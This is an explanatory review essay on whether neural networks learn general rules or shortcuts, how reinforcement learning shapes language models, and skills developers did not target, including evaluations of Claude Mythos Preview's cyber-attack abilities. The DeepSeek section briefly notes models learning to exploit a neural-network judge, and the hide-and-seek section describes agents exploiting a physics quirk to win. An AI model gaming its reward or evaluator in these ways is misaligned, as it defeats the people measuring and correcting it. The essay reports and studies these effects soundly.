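Johannes Kepler could predict the positions of planets from the shapes of their orbits decades before Isaac Newton explained those shapes with a law of gravity. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a transformer that learned to predict planets' positions would also learn the law behind them. They trained it on 10 million simulated sequences of planets moving around a sun, and its predictions explained more than 99.99 percent of the variation in planets' positions in new solar systems.

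Vafa and colleagues then fine-tuned the network to predict the force on each planet. Under Newton's law, this force is proportional to the product of the two masses divided by the square of the distance between them. If the network had already learned to work with masses and distances, a small amount of extra training should have been enough. But when it was trained on 1 percent of the true forces from our own solar system, its predictions were poor. The researchers then fine-tuned it on a larger set and used a program to search for the formula that best described its predictions. Five samples of solar systems gave five different formulas, none of them close to Newton's. One depended only on the cosine of the cosine of a mass. When they repeated the search with a comparison model given the true masses, positions and velocities, it found the correct law every time.

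Some of the error may come from the task itself. A light planet's orbit hardly depends on its own mass, but the force on it does, so the positions may contain little information about that mass. This wouldn't explain such strange formulas, though. Predicting orbits also doesn't require Newton's law, because Kepler's ellipses are enough. The result is strong evidence that a network can predict accurately without learning the deepest explanation of the data, but weaker evidence that this network had no orderly model of any kind.

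*From Kepler to Newton* (2026) argues that small changes can fix the problem. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 separate tokens, so the network had no built-in information about which positions are close together. The newer paper adds a few simple assumptions, such as that space is smooth and that the next position depends mainly on the recent past. These assumptions contain very little physics, but people chose them. With them, a transformer can learn a Newtonian model, and the length of the context determines which model it learns.

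Vafa and colleagues ran a similar test on Othello. They gave every possible board a random label, 0 or 1, and fine-tuned networks on a small number of examples. A network that relies on the board should give the same answer for any two games that lead to the same board. A transformer pretrained on Othello scored 0.70 out of 1 on this measure, no better than one with no pretraining. On giving different answers for different boards, it scored 0.62, while the one with no pretraining scored 0.84. The networks tended to treat two boards alike if both allowed the same next moves.

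This result is compatible with the successful interventions on Othello-GPT because the two kinds of experiment test different things. The interventions tested whether the network's representation of the board affects the predictions it was trained to make. The fine-tuning tested whether the network readily uses that representation for a new purpose, which is closer to transfer. Beckmann and colleagues add that a network can tend to group states by their legal moves and still have an accurate map, as the taxi network did.

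### Arithmetic without a single method

Language models contain too much machinery for anyone to check it all, but arithmetic is a skill with an obvious general method. Most people learn to add long numbers column by column, carrying digits when necessary. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) investigated what four language models, including two versions of Llama 3, do instead. They used short prompts such as "226 − 68 =", which the model had to answer immediately with a single token.

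Activation patching revealed a circuit that accounted for 96 percent of the performance of the smaller version of Llama 3 on prompts it had answered correctly. In the later feed-forward modules, the circuit needed only about 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5 percent of the total. Each neuron responded to a simple pattern. For example, one responded to subtractions with a result between 150 and 180, and raised the scores of the numbers in that range.

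A few such neurons can together pick out an exact answer, even if none of them carries out the subtraction. Suppose one favours results from 150 to 180, another favours those that end in 8, and a third favours those that leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 3. The first two leave 158, 168 and 178, and only 158 also fits the third.

Nikankin and colleagues assigned 91 percent of the most important neurons to a type of heuristic. They conclude that the models combine a "bag of heuristics" rather than memorising the answers or using a robust algorithm. They also found that these heuristics developed gradually during training and explained most of the model's accuracy from early on, so they did not replace an earlier method.

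The researchers chose the categories after looking at the neurons, and a neuron only had to match a pattern fairly well to count. A more important question is whether a combination of simple patterns can itself be an algorithm. The trigonometric method for modular addition also combines several signals that are inconclusive on their own, but they follow one formula that works for every pair of numbers, whereas a bag of heuristics can fail on some pairs. To find out which of these a model uses, researchers need to test it where individual heuristics no longer apply, for example on much larger numbers.

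Jack Lindsey and colleagues found something in between when they studied Claude 3.5 Haiku. To add 36 and 59, the model uses two paths at once. One roughly estimates the answer, and the other works out from the 6 and the 9 that the last digit is 5. Together they give 95. This differs from the method taught at school, and the second path relies on something like a memorised table of single-digit sums.

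But Claude also uses the entries in this table when the text doesn't mention addition. The component for adding a 6 and a 9 was active when Claude predicted the year of a scientific article from the journal's volume number. Volume 36 of a journal that started in 1960 appeared in 1995, which is 1959 + 36. This is good evidence of reuse across tasks, and it suggests that a component can work as a shortcut and still apply fairly generally. Nikankin and colleagues found less sharing than one might expect, since roughly 45 percent of the important neurons for each of the four arithmetic operations were unique to that operation.

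In all these experiments, the model has to answer in one step. A model that writes out its work can follow the column method in text and use its internal heuristics only for small sums, much as people do. Weak arithmetic in a single step therefore doesn't rule out a general method carried out over many steps.

### Fractured representations and extracted programs

The repeated local rules in Othello-GPT resemble a broader problem that Kumar and colleagues describe in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025). They object to the common assumption that networks develop better internal representations as they grow. They hypothesize that ordinary training tends to produce representations that are *fractured* and *entangled*. A representation is fractured when the network stores what should be one piece of information in several disconnected places, and entangled when behaviours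 that should be independent affect each other.

"Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning" compares networks that each produce a single picture. Some evolved over a long process in which people kept choosing pictures they found interesting, with no fixed target. The others were trained by gradient descent to reproduce the same pictures. The outputs matched, but the evolved networks were much better organised inside, which shows that networks with identical outputs can work very differently. The comparison doesn't show that gradient descent must make a language model similarly disorganised, because a network that draws one picture is a very unusual case and the evolutionary process also differed from training in having no target.

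*Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) describes the same problem in terms of cause and effect. Two representations can make the same predictions on all observed data but different predictions about what would happen if someone changed part of the system. Researchers can tell them apart by intervening inside the network or by changing the test situation, as with the taxi detours, but not by collecting more test data of the same kind.

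Training does sometimes produce a compact procedure. *Opening the AI black box* (2024) describes a method that tries to convert what a small recurrent network has learned, such as how to add binary numbers, into ordinary computer code. It succeeded on 32 of 62 tasks. This is stronger evidence than a probe provides, because people can read and run the resulting program. The other 30 tasks are inconclusive, since the method may have missed an algorithm. But the networks were tiny and the tasks all had neat solutions, so the success rate is weak evidence of how much of a language model could be rewritten this way.

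### Unfamiliar games

The taxi networks had at most 1.5 billion weights, Othello-GPT had about 25 million, and each was trained on only one kind of data. One way to find out whether much larger language models can work out new rules is to test them on games they have never seen. The ARC Prize Foundation, which develops tests of general intelligence, released a set of such games in March 2026 and described them in *ARC-AGI-3*. The games come without instructions, so a player has to experiment to learn what each action does and what counts as winning. The score depends on how efficiently the player acts compared with people, who can solve all of the games.

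When ARC-AGI-3 was released in March, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50 percent. In July, the Foundation's *Claude Opus 5* reported a score of 30.16 percent for Opus 5, and in September, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported 62.7 percent for Astra. The Foundation got these results on games it has not published, so the models are unlikely to have memorised the solutions. The claim that language models can only apply shortcuts from familiar situations would have been easy to defend in March, but it is much harder to defend given the September score.

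The scores are weaker evidence of how the models succeed. They might build an accurate internal model of each game, or they might have many heuristics for exploring games, such as trying every action once and noting what moves. Those heuristics would also be quite general. Developers may also have trained their models on many similar games, which would make the skill targeted. To settle this, researchers would need to look inside the models during play, as they did with Othello-GPT.

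Astra also scored 99.9 percent on the same day with a different *harness*, the software that passes the game to the model and the model's actions back to the game. The 62.7 percent comes from the Foundation's standard harness, which works the same way for every company's models and so allows a fair comparison. The other harness let Astra use features that OpenAI had designed for managing its context, the text available to the model as it plays. These features matter in a long game because a model that loses its notes has to discover the rules again. The model was the same in both tests, so the extra 37 points came from software that engineers wrote. Training could have contributed only the model's ability to use that software.

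## Whether reinforcement learning creates new strategies

Next-token training rewards a network for matching existing text. Reinforcement learning scores the network's own attempts, so it could produce strategies that no person has used or written down. It has done so in games. Researchers disagree about whether it also does so in language models or mostly makes them use what they learned in pretraining more reliably.

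### Strengthening what the network tries

Most reinforcement learning for language models uses a *policy gradient*, which changes each weight as follows:

new weight = old weight + step size × advantage × slope of log p

Here p is the network's probability for the output it produced, and the slope is how fast log p rises as the weight rises. The *advantage* is the output's score minus the usual score, so the update makes better-than-usual outputs more likely and worse ones less likely. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), a popular version, also limits how far one round of updates can move these probabilities.

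Suppose a network uses method A on 90 percent of its attempts at a type of problem and method B on the other 10 percent. A gives the right answer 20 percent of the time and B 60 percent, so the network is right 24 percent of the time overall. In the simplest case, the network has one adjustable number per method and converts these numbers into probabilities. Reinforcement learning then raises B's number, on average, in proportion to B's probability times the difference between B's success rate and the overall rate. This product is 0.1 × (0.6 − 0.24) = 0.036. If the network used B only once in a thousand attempts, the product would be about 0.0004, or 90 times smaller. If it never used B, the product would be zero and training would not raise B's number, however high B's success rate was.

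A real network is less restricted, because different outputs share components. If an agent earns a reward after pushing a box against a door, the update may also make it more likely to push boxes against gaps in a wall, which it has never tried. But learning still has to start from something the network does at least occasionally, so *exploration*, or trying unusual actions, is very important. Often the only source of exploration is that the network picks each move or token at random according to its probabilities.

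Random attempts rarely succeed when the reward comes only at the end of a long sequence. If a task needs ten right choices in a row, each between two options, about one random attempt in a thousand succeeds. With twenty choices, about one in a million does. If the first few right choices are also rewarded, the network can learn those first and then reach the later ones more often. As with parity, a strategy is much harder to find if it is rewarded only when complete.

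### Go and chess

In 2016, Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players. Its 37th move in the second game astonished commentators because hardly any strong player would have considered it. AlphaGo had learned partly from human games. Its successor AlphaZero, given only the rules, learned Go and chess by playing against itself.

Much of what AlphaZero found was already familiar to people. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that probes could detect many human chess concepts in its network, although it had never seen a human game and its training did not reward humanlike play. Many of these concepts became detectable around the time its knowledge of openings was developing rapidly.

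Some of what AlphaZero learned seems to have been new. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, searched for concepts without deciding beforehand what they might be. They drew candidates from the network's internal activity and from the lines of play that its search selected. They kept those that human games did not seem to contain and that another network could learn from examples. Four grandmasters tried to solve positions that illustrated these concepts, studied AlphaZero's moves, and then did better on further positions. Only four players took part, and some of the improvement may have come from getting used to this kind of puzzle. Still, AlphaZero learned without human examples, so it is hard to explain what it learned as a reshuffling of them.

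Engineers gave AlphaZero a lot of help, though, by building in a tree search. For each position, the network suggests promising moves and estimates who is winning. These outputs guide the search, which usually finds a better move than the network's first suggestion. Training then adjusts the network to match the moves the search chose and to predict the winner. This differs from a plain policy gradient because the search can find good moves that the network would rarely have played. The network becomes more likely to suggest those moves itself, so the next search starts with better suggestions.

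Engineers wrote the search procedure that improves on the network's current play, but the network learned which positions are good. Experiments on Leela's look-ahead suggest that the network can also learn to do some of this search itself.

### Hide-and-seek

Agents can also find new tactics without a search program. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) trained teams of agents to play hide-and-seek in a simulated arena with walls, movable boxes and ramps. At each moment, the hiders received +1 if all were out of sight and −1 if a seeker could see any of them, and the seekers received the opposite. The seekers could not move for the first 40 percent of each game. The agents could grab objects and lock them in place, but they were not directly rewarded for doing so.

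The agents learned by PPO from games against each other, and went through six stages:

| Stage | New tactic | Approximate number of games played |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Seekers chase and hiders run away | from the start |
| 2 | Hiders build shelters from boxes and lock them | 25 million |
| 3 | Seekers use ramps to jump into the shelters | 100 million |
| 4 | Hiders move the ramps to the edge of the arena and lock them | 110 million |
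| 5 | Seekers climb from a locked ramp onto a box and "surf" it to the shelter | 380 million |
| 6 | Hiders lock all the boxes before building | later |

Surfing works because of a quirk in the simulation. An agent can push itself along even when it isn't on the ground, so if it stands on a box and grabs it, the box moves too. Baker and colleagues had expected the fourth stage to be the last, and the two that followed surprised them.

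Competition helped to solve the problem of exploration. Whenever one team found a tactic that worked, the other team faced a new problem of roughly the right difficulty, because its old tactic had stopped working. The reward also came in small pieces, so even a clumsy first use of a ramp could earn something. A seeker that got over a wall near the end of a game was still rewarded for the few moments in which it saw a hider.

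These tactics are good evidence that a policy gradient can build strategies nobody demonstrated or rewarded directly. But engineers had put the boxes, ramps and locks in the arena and randomized its layout, and fewer stages appeared when they reduced the variation. The tactics also did not amount to a broad understanding of objects. When Baker and colleagues retrained the agents on other tests, such as navigation and construction, the earlier hide-and-seek training helped on some of them, but not by much.

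### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that language models differ from these agents in two important ways. First, a language model picks from tens of thousands of tokens at every step, while a Go player has at most 361 points on which to put a stone. Second, random exploration from scratch would almost never earn a reward with so many options, so reinforcement learning starts from a pretrained model, known as the *base model*, whose attempts are already sensible. This makes success possible, but it also keeps exploration close to what pretraining made likely, because most attempts that stray far from it are nonsense and score badly.

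The best-known experiment of this kind is DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes. Researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek took their pretrained model DeepSeek-V3-Base and trained it by reinforcement learning without first fine-tuning it on worked solutions. They gave it two rewards with equal weight:

- **Accuracy.** The final answer to a maths problem is correct, or a program passes its tests.
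- **Format.** The model puts its reasoning between designated markers before giving the answer.

Neither reward depends on how the model reasons. The researchers also avoided using another neural network as the judge, because they had found that models learn to exploit one during long training.

The model wrote 16 answers to each question. The advantage of an answer was its score minus the average of the 16 scores, divided by their standard deviation. If only accuracy is scored and 4 of the 16 answers are right, each right answer has an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If all 16 are wrong, every score equals the average, so accuracy gives the model nothing to learn from. For a question that the model gets right 1 percent of the time, all 16 answers will be wrong 85 percent of the time.

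On AIME 2024, a difficult American maths competition, the model's single-attempt accuracy rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent, and reached 86.7 percent when the researchers took the most common of several answers. Both final scores are well above the average human competitor's. The model's answers also grew steadily longer during training, and it increasingly checked its work and tried alternatives. In one answer, it interrupted an algebraic derivation with "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here" and started again. The researchers used "aha moment" for a point in training when the model suddenly began using the word "wait" more often in such reflections, which they presented as a distinct change in how it reasoned.

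Nobody rewarded length or self-correction directly, so these habits probably grew because they led to more right answers. But the training setup also contributed to the longer answers. The researchers prompted the model to think before answering, and at step 8,200 of 10,400 they doubled the maximum length to 65,536 tokens, at which point both accuracy and length jumped.

Reinforcement learning probably didn't create self-correction either. Yue and colleagues cite three studies from 2025 that trace it to the base models, and they print an example from Qwen2.5-7B, a base model with 7 billion weights. The problem asks how many of a town's 900 residents own all four of certain items. The model first gets a negative number, rejects it as impossible, starts again and reaches a contradiction. It then switches to a different approach and gets the right answer, 73, although two sums in that last calculation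 are each off by 100 and the errors cancel out. The researchers picked this answer by hand from 2,048 attempts at some of the hardest AIME problems, so it shows that the model could correct itself before reinforcement learning but gives little evidence of how often it did.

### What a success rate can hide

A rise in accuracy from 15.6 to 77.9 percent could mean that the model learned to solve problems it previously could not solve. It could also mean that it now usually solves problems it used to solve occasionally. To separate these possibilities, researchers use *pass@k*, the probability that at least one of k attempts is right. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then

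pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If a model solves a problem 1 percent of the time, its pass@1 is 1 percent, but its pass@256 is 1 − 0.99^256, or about 92 percent. If training raises its success rate to 80 percent, pass@1 rises 80-fold, while pass@256 rises by only about 8 percentage points. A success rate of 0.1 percent gives a pass@256 of about 23 percent, and 0.01 percent gives 2.5 percent.

Researchers don't know p, so they estimate pass@k by collecting n attempts, of which c are right. They calculate the fraction of possible groups of k attempts that contain no right answer, and subtract it from 1. For example, if one of four attempts is right, three of the six possible pairs leave it out, so the estimate of pass@2 is 50 percent.

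Training can raise a model's average pass@k across many problems when k is small and lower it when k is large. Suppose a base model solves one problem 30 percent of the time and another 1 percent of the time. After training, it solves the first 90 percent of the time and never solves the second. Average pass@1 rises from 15.5 to 45 percent, but average pass@256 falls from about 96 to 50 percent. The base model has the higher average from eight attempts onward.

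### Base models with many attempts

Yue and colleagues found this pattern in models with 7 to 32 billion weights, on tests of mathematics, programming and reasoning about pictures. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models caught up and usually overtook them after tens or hundreds. On one maths test, the 32-billion-weight base model led by about 9 percentage points at 128 attempts. The following results come from a single training run that started from Qwen2.5-7B:

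| Training steps | Omni-MATH, 1 attempt | Omni-MATH, 256 attempts | MATH500, 1 attempt | MATH500, 256 attempts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 (base model) | 10.2% | 69.1% | 34.5% | 96.2% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% | 74.4% | 97.2% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% | 75.4% | 96.0% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% | 76.3% | 95.4% |

Training greatly improves the model's results with one attempt, mostly early on. With 256 attempts, its results slowly get worse as training continues, although at step 150 the model was still slightly ahead of the base model on MATH500.

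The results on individual problems are similar. On AIME 2024, the base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once, and a trained version solved 19 of those 23 and no others. In a sample of programming problems, the trained model solved 20, only one of which the base model had not solved. The base model's lead remained when the two models' answers were equally varied, so a loss of variety explains only part of it.

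Lucky guesses could inflate the base model's score, since it gets many attempts at each problem. Yue and colleagues therefore read the base model's solutions to the hardest problems in GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. For 24 of the 25 problems it had answered correctly, at least one solution was valid. Lucky guesses are also unlikely to explain the programming results, because it is almost impossible to guess a program that passes all its tests.

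Yue and colleagues go further and conclude, on thinner evidence, that all the trained model's reasoning paths were already present in the base model. They found that the base model gave the trained model's answers about the same probability as its own more typical answers, but they checked this on only two AIME problems. The training runs were also fairly short, and they leave open whether much more training could take a model past its base. Imitating new solutions clearly can, since a model they tested that had trained on solutions written by DeepSeek-R1 did better than its base model at every number of attempts.

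### Selecting between known methods

Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026), in *Select and Improve*, removed some of the uncertainty by controlling which methods a model knew before reinforcement learning. They taught a small Qwen model arithmetic modulo 11 with arbitrary symbols in place of the numbers, so that it could not rely much on arithmetic it already knew. *Evaluation* problems give a starting number and a list of operations and ask for the result, while *inversion* problems give the operations and the result and ask for the starting number. The model could learn to work forward through the operations, which suits evaluation, or to undo them from the end, which suits inversion.

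They fine-tuned one version on forward solutions, one on backward solutions, and one on a random mixture. All three got about 80 percent of short problems right. During reinforcement learning on longer problems, the forward version levelled off at about 60 percent and the backward version at about 50 percent, because each improved only on the problems that suited its method. Neither discovered the other's method. The mixed version rose to at least 95 percent on both kinds of problem, mainly by learning to use the right method for each.

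Krishnamurthy and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning selects and improves existing methods, and they saw no new ones emerge. They also suggest that selection can explain why habits such as backtracking become more common. When 90 percent of the training problems were evaluation problems, about 90 percent of the model's solutions came to use forward reasoning, because it suited those problems.

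This is some of the clearest evidence for the sceptical view, though it comes from a 1.5-billion-weight model on an artificial task. But the mixed version did learn which method to use for which problem, which its examples didn't show because they assigned the two methods at random. Whether a rule for choosing between known methods counts as a new strategy depends on how one defines the term.

### Combining known skills

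The strongest case that reinforcement learning creates new abilities comes from teaching models to combine skills they already have. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, used made-up functions that transform strings of letters. For instance, if one function reverses a string and another doubles each letter, applying them in that order turns "ab" into "bbaa". The model first learned what each function does. Reinforcement learning on combinations of two functions then enabled it to handle pairs it had not seen together and chains of more than two. The skill also carried over to a different task if the model already knew that task's basic operations. Next-token training on the same data produced none of these results.

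The type of practice seems to be crucial. According to Yuan and colleagues, a model that used reinforcement learning only on single functions became very good at them but could not combine them. *OMEGA* (2025) found that, in mathematics, models trained on two separate skills often solved more than 69 percent of the problems on each skill but almost always failed on problems that needed both. On problems that called for a qualitatively different approach, their accuracy stayed near zero in most settings. The two papers mostly agree about combining skills, since *OMEGA*'s training also left out problems that required it.

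Later work has strengthened the case for training on combinations. *Composition-RL* (2026) joined maths problems together so that the answer to one was needed for the next. After training on pairs, a 4-billion-weight model solved 69 percent of chains of three, compared with 40 percent after ordinary reinforcement learning. For a 30-billion-weight model, the figures were 78 and 58 percent. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) found that practising combined tasks also improves the separate skills, but that practising the skills separately may not be enough for tasks that combine them.

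A model could handle longer chains just by continuing for more steps, which would be a fairly trivial extension. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) looked at this in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* using Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. With 3, 5, 7 and 2, the solution (3 + 5) × (7 − 2) = 40 splits the work into two equal parts, while 3 + (5 × (7 − 2)) = 28 nests the operations inside one another. After reinforcement learning, models could solve problems with more numbers than they had seen in training, and problems whose solutions had unfamiliar structures. They mastered balanced structures before deeply nested ones, and remained unreliable on structures that put most of the work on the right, as the second example does. So the models had learned to reuse parts of solutions, but not equally well in every arrangement.

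Yuan and colleagues also object to how their opponents use pass@k. They argue that reinforcement learning seems only to rerank answers when the base model already does well with many attempts. This objection is fair for MATH500, where the base model scored 96.2 percent with 256 attempts and had almost no room to improve. It is less convincing for Omni-MATH, where nearly a third of the problems remained unsolved and training still did not help.

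Both sides agree that a model must have the component skills before reinforcement learning can teach it to combine them. Krishnamurthy and colleagues treat better chaining of steps as an improvement in existing methods, whereas Yuan and colleagues call it a new skill. By Krishnamurthy and colleagues' standard, a person who can add and multiply learns nothing new when they learn long multiplication. That seems too strict, because most human skills combine simpler ones.

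### Why some abilities get lost

Two papers from the second half of 2026 explain why the base model can outperform the trained one. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) traces the loss in ability to problems that the base model rarely solves. Training uses a small group of attempts at each problem, which may not include a right answer. Nothing then protects the model's ability to solve that problem while updates for other problems change the same weights. The paper tests a remedy that strengthens right answers only where the base model gives enough of them and otherwise keeps the model close to its original behaviour. In a study with 3,000 problems, the model lost the ability to solve problems that the base model occasionally solved after ordinary training, while the remedy preserved these rare successes. This suggests that the loss is at least partly a side effect of the training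 method, but it doesn't show that training can create new successes.

*There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) argues that training involves a trade-off either way. It models training as a change in how often a network uses each of a fixed set of strategies. Each update multiplies a strategy's share by a factor that depends on its score, then rescales the shares to add up to 1. The paper proves that once strategies specialise, any update that raises pass@1 lowers the success rate on at least one problem. If the losses fall on the hardest problems, the base model overtakes the trained one given enough attempts.

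The proof cannot settle whether training creates new strategies, because in its model training only multiplies each strategy's existing share, so a strategy that starts at zero stays there. The model also seems to use the same mixture of strategies for every problem, whereas Krishnamurthy and colleagues' network learned to recognise which method a problem needed and improved on both kinds of problem. A network that can distinguish between kinds of problem may therefore avoid much of the trade-off.

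Another response is to make hard problems reachable. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that training with a curriculum can extend a model's reasoning beyond that of its base model. A curriculum orders the problems so that the model has intermediate successes to learn from, which a single hard problem doesn't provide. Competition helped the hide-and-seek agents in much the same way.

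### When the difference stops mattering

For many practical purposes, the usefulness of a model that rarely finds the right answer depends on whether anyone can pick that answer out. If a program can check a proof automatically, a model that succeeds 1 percent of the time is still useful, since it needs about 100 attempts on average. If nobody can easily check the answer, one right answer among 99 wrong ones is of little use. In that case, a model that gives the right answer 80 percent of the time has a capability that its base model lacks, even if training added no new way of reasoning, because a capability has to be reliable.

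The distinction is even less clear for long tasks. Suppose a task has 20 steps, all of which must go right, and the base model gets each one right half the time. It completes the whole task about once in a million attempts, so its chance of succeeding at least once in 256 attempts is only about 0.02 percent. If training raises the success rate on each step to 95 percent, the model completes the task 36 percent of the time. Training has only made the model more reliable at each step, but the model can now often complete a task that the base model would almost never complete.

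Yue and colleagues acknowledge a related problem with their measure. Given enough attempts, even a program that picked tokens at random would write a correct solution. The claim that a base model could already solve a problem therefore means little without a limit on the number of attempts. They defend their limits, 128 to 1,024 attempts, as practical.

The distinction still helps predict what further training will do. If reinforcement learning mostly selects among strategies the base model already has, developers can roughly preview the trained model by sampling the base model thousands of times. But they would miss combinations of skills that are too rare to appear in the samples, even when the base model already has each skill.

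## Skills that developers did not aim at or foresee

Sampling a base model reveals only the skills that someone thinks to test. Some models have surprised the people who trained them, and companies have said that they never trained for some skills. Whether developers foresaw a skill is a separate question from whether they aimed for it, and the second is usually harder for outsiders to check.

### The sentiment neuron

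*Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment* (Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever, 2017) describes a recurrent network trained to predict the next character in 82 million Amazon product reviews. The training data did not label reviews as positive or negative. But when the researchers examined the network's 4,096 units, they found one whose value was high in favourable passages and low in unfavourable ones. A cut-off on this unit alone correctly classified 92.3 percent of a standard set of film reviews as positive or negative, compared with 92.9 percent for a classifier that used all 4,096 units. Fixing the unit at a high or low value while the network generated text made it write favourable or unfavourable reviews, respectively.

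Sentiment affects so much of a review that a single number representing it helps to predict many later characters. If a customer writes that a kettle leaked, for example, the review is more likely to end with "waste of money" than with "highly recommended".

The researchers partly targeted the network's ability to detect sentiment through their choice of training data, although people often cite it as a skill that nobody aimed at. The loss had no term for sentiment, but the researchers wanted to find out whether the network would learn it, and they chose product reviews because these resembled the texts in their tests. They were surprised that the network had put almost all of its information about sentiment into one unit.

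### French from English web pages

GPT-2's ability to translate is a better example. In *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019) trained the model on about 40 gigabytes of web text, after deliberately removing non-English pages. They gave it a few pairs of English and French sentences, followed by a new sentence to translate.

GPT-2's translations were poor, but they clearly showed some skill. On a common 0-to-100 measure of overlap with human translations, GPT-2 scored 11.5 from French to English, while the best system trained without paired translations scored 33.5. From English to French, GPT-2 scored only 5, slightly worse than replacing each word using a bilingual word list. It probably did better into English because it was trained on so much English text and needed only a rough understanding of the French.

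The researchers had not aimed at this skill and had even filtered out most of the data that would have taught it, so they wrote that the result surprised them. But a language detector still found about 10 megabytes of French in the remaining text, or 0.025 percent of the total, and some English pages quoted a French phrase next to its translation. GPT-2 therefore shows that a model can learn a skill from a very small amount of incidental data, but it doesn't show that a model can learn one without any such data.

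### The Google model and Bengali

In April 2023, the American television programme *60 Minutes* reported that a Google model had learned Bengali by itself, although its training had not included the language. James Manyika, a Google executive, said on the programme that after very little prompting in the language, the model could translate all of Bengali.

The AI researcher Margaret Mitchell, who used to work at Google, pointed out that this was wrong. Google's paper on PaLM, the model in question, listed Bengali among the languages in its training data. Bengali made up only 0.026 percent of the text, but PaLM trained on 780 billion tokens, so that came to about 200 million tokens. If a Bengali word takes four tokens on average, someone who hears 20,000 words a day would need about seven years to hear that much.

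Google replied that PaLM had learned to continue sentences in many languages, including Bengali, but that nobody had trained it to translate between them. This is a much weaker claim, since it means that Bengali was in the training data and only translation was untargeted, as it was in GPT-2. It also means the skill was fairly easy to foresee, because four years earlier GPT-2 had learned to translate after training on far less foreign text.

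### Cybersecurity in Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026, Anthropic announced a model called Claude Mythos Preview but gave access only to selected partners, for defensive work. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the company restricted access largely because of the model's skill at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software.

Anthropic's security researchers wrote in an accompanying blog post that they had not explicitly trained the model to have these capabilities, which they called "a downstream consequence of general improvements in code, reasoning, and autonomy." This is plausible because repairing a weakness takes much of the same knowledge as exploiting it. A programmer fixing a flaw has to understand what input would make the program misbehave. Training that rewards a model for repairing programs could therefore also make it better at attacking them.

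Some reports have gone further than Anthropic. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, a news article on the website of the education company DeepLearning.AI, states that Anthropic did not train the model on security-related tasks at all. But a company can train a model on related tasks, such as repairing insecure code, without explicitly training it for the ability in question. The training text almost certainly contained a lot of writing about security too, since Anthropic collects text from public websites. The blog post therefore supports the claim that the company did not aim at this level of skill, but not the claim that security was absent from the training.

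The UK government's AI Security Institute tested the model independently. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes two kinds of test. In the simpler kind, a model must break into a deliberately vulnerable system and retrieve hidden text. Before April 2025, no model could complete any of the Institute's expert-level tasks of this kind. Mythos Preview succeeded 73 percent of the time.

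The other kind simulates an attack on a whole computer network. The Institute estimates that one 32-step simulation would take a person about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts, and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Mythos Preview did not finish another simulation, which involved industrial equipment. It got stuck in the ordinary office systems, so the failure is weak evidence of how well it can handle the equipment.

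These results show that the model has the skill in a controlled setting. They are weaker evidence about well-protected organisations, because the simulated networks had no active defenders and the model was not penalised for actions that would have set off an alarm. The AI Security Institute expects that the model would have done better with more than the 100 million tokens it was allowed for each attempt.

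### Whether anyone saw it coming

It was easy to foresee that AI models would get better at cybersecurity, because the Institute had tracked their skills since 2023 and had repeatedly built harder tests to keep up. It is less clear whether anyone could have predicted such a large improvement in April 2026.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) offers the best public estimate of how far Mythos Preview's cybersecurity skills exceeded the existing trend. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks into one index and found that the model was about seven months ahead of the roughly straight trend since early 2025, with a 90 percent interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was two to three months ahead. Someone who had extended the trend would have expected Mythos Preview's level of skill in late 2026.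 But Epoch AI compiled the index two months after the model's announcement, so the result doesn't show that anyone made such a forecast in advance.

The benchmarks in this index mostly measure how well a model can exploit weaknesses that people already know about. The evidence for a large improvement in finding new ones is less clear. Among 21 organisations that Epoch AI examined, the number of publicly recorded serious weaknesses was 142 percent above the 2025 level in April and 262 percent above it in May. But Anthropic had offered its partners up to $100 million in access to the model, and a search that large might have found many of the same weaknesses with an older model.

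The experience of curl's maintainers supports this doubt. They had already used several AI tools to look for weaknesses in curl, a widely used and heavily checked program. Mythos Preview found one minor weakness that those tools had missed and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI concludes that earlier models were already very good at finding weaknesses, and that the new model's advantage probably lies more in judging which ones matter and raising fewer false alarms.

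Anthropic had some warning during training, but nothing specific. According to the company, early signs suggested that the model would have very strong general capabilities. It was worried enough that, for the first time, it held a 24-hour review before letting its staff use an early version widely.

### How much "untargeted" depends on the developer's word

The best evidence of what a developer aimed at would be its training records, which developers rarely publish. Anthropic describes the training data for Mythos Preview only as a mix of public information from the internet, public and private datasets, and text written by other models. It also mentions "substantial post-training" but does not list the tasks in this general description. The company attributes the model's unusually large overall gains to advances by human researchers and withholds the details because they are "research-sensitive".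 Outsiders therefore cannot check its claim that cybersecurity was not an explicit target.

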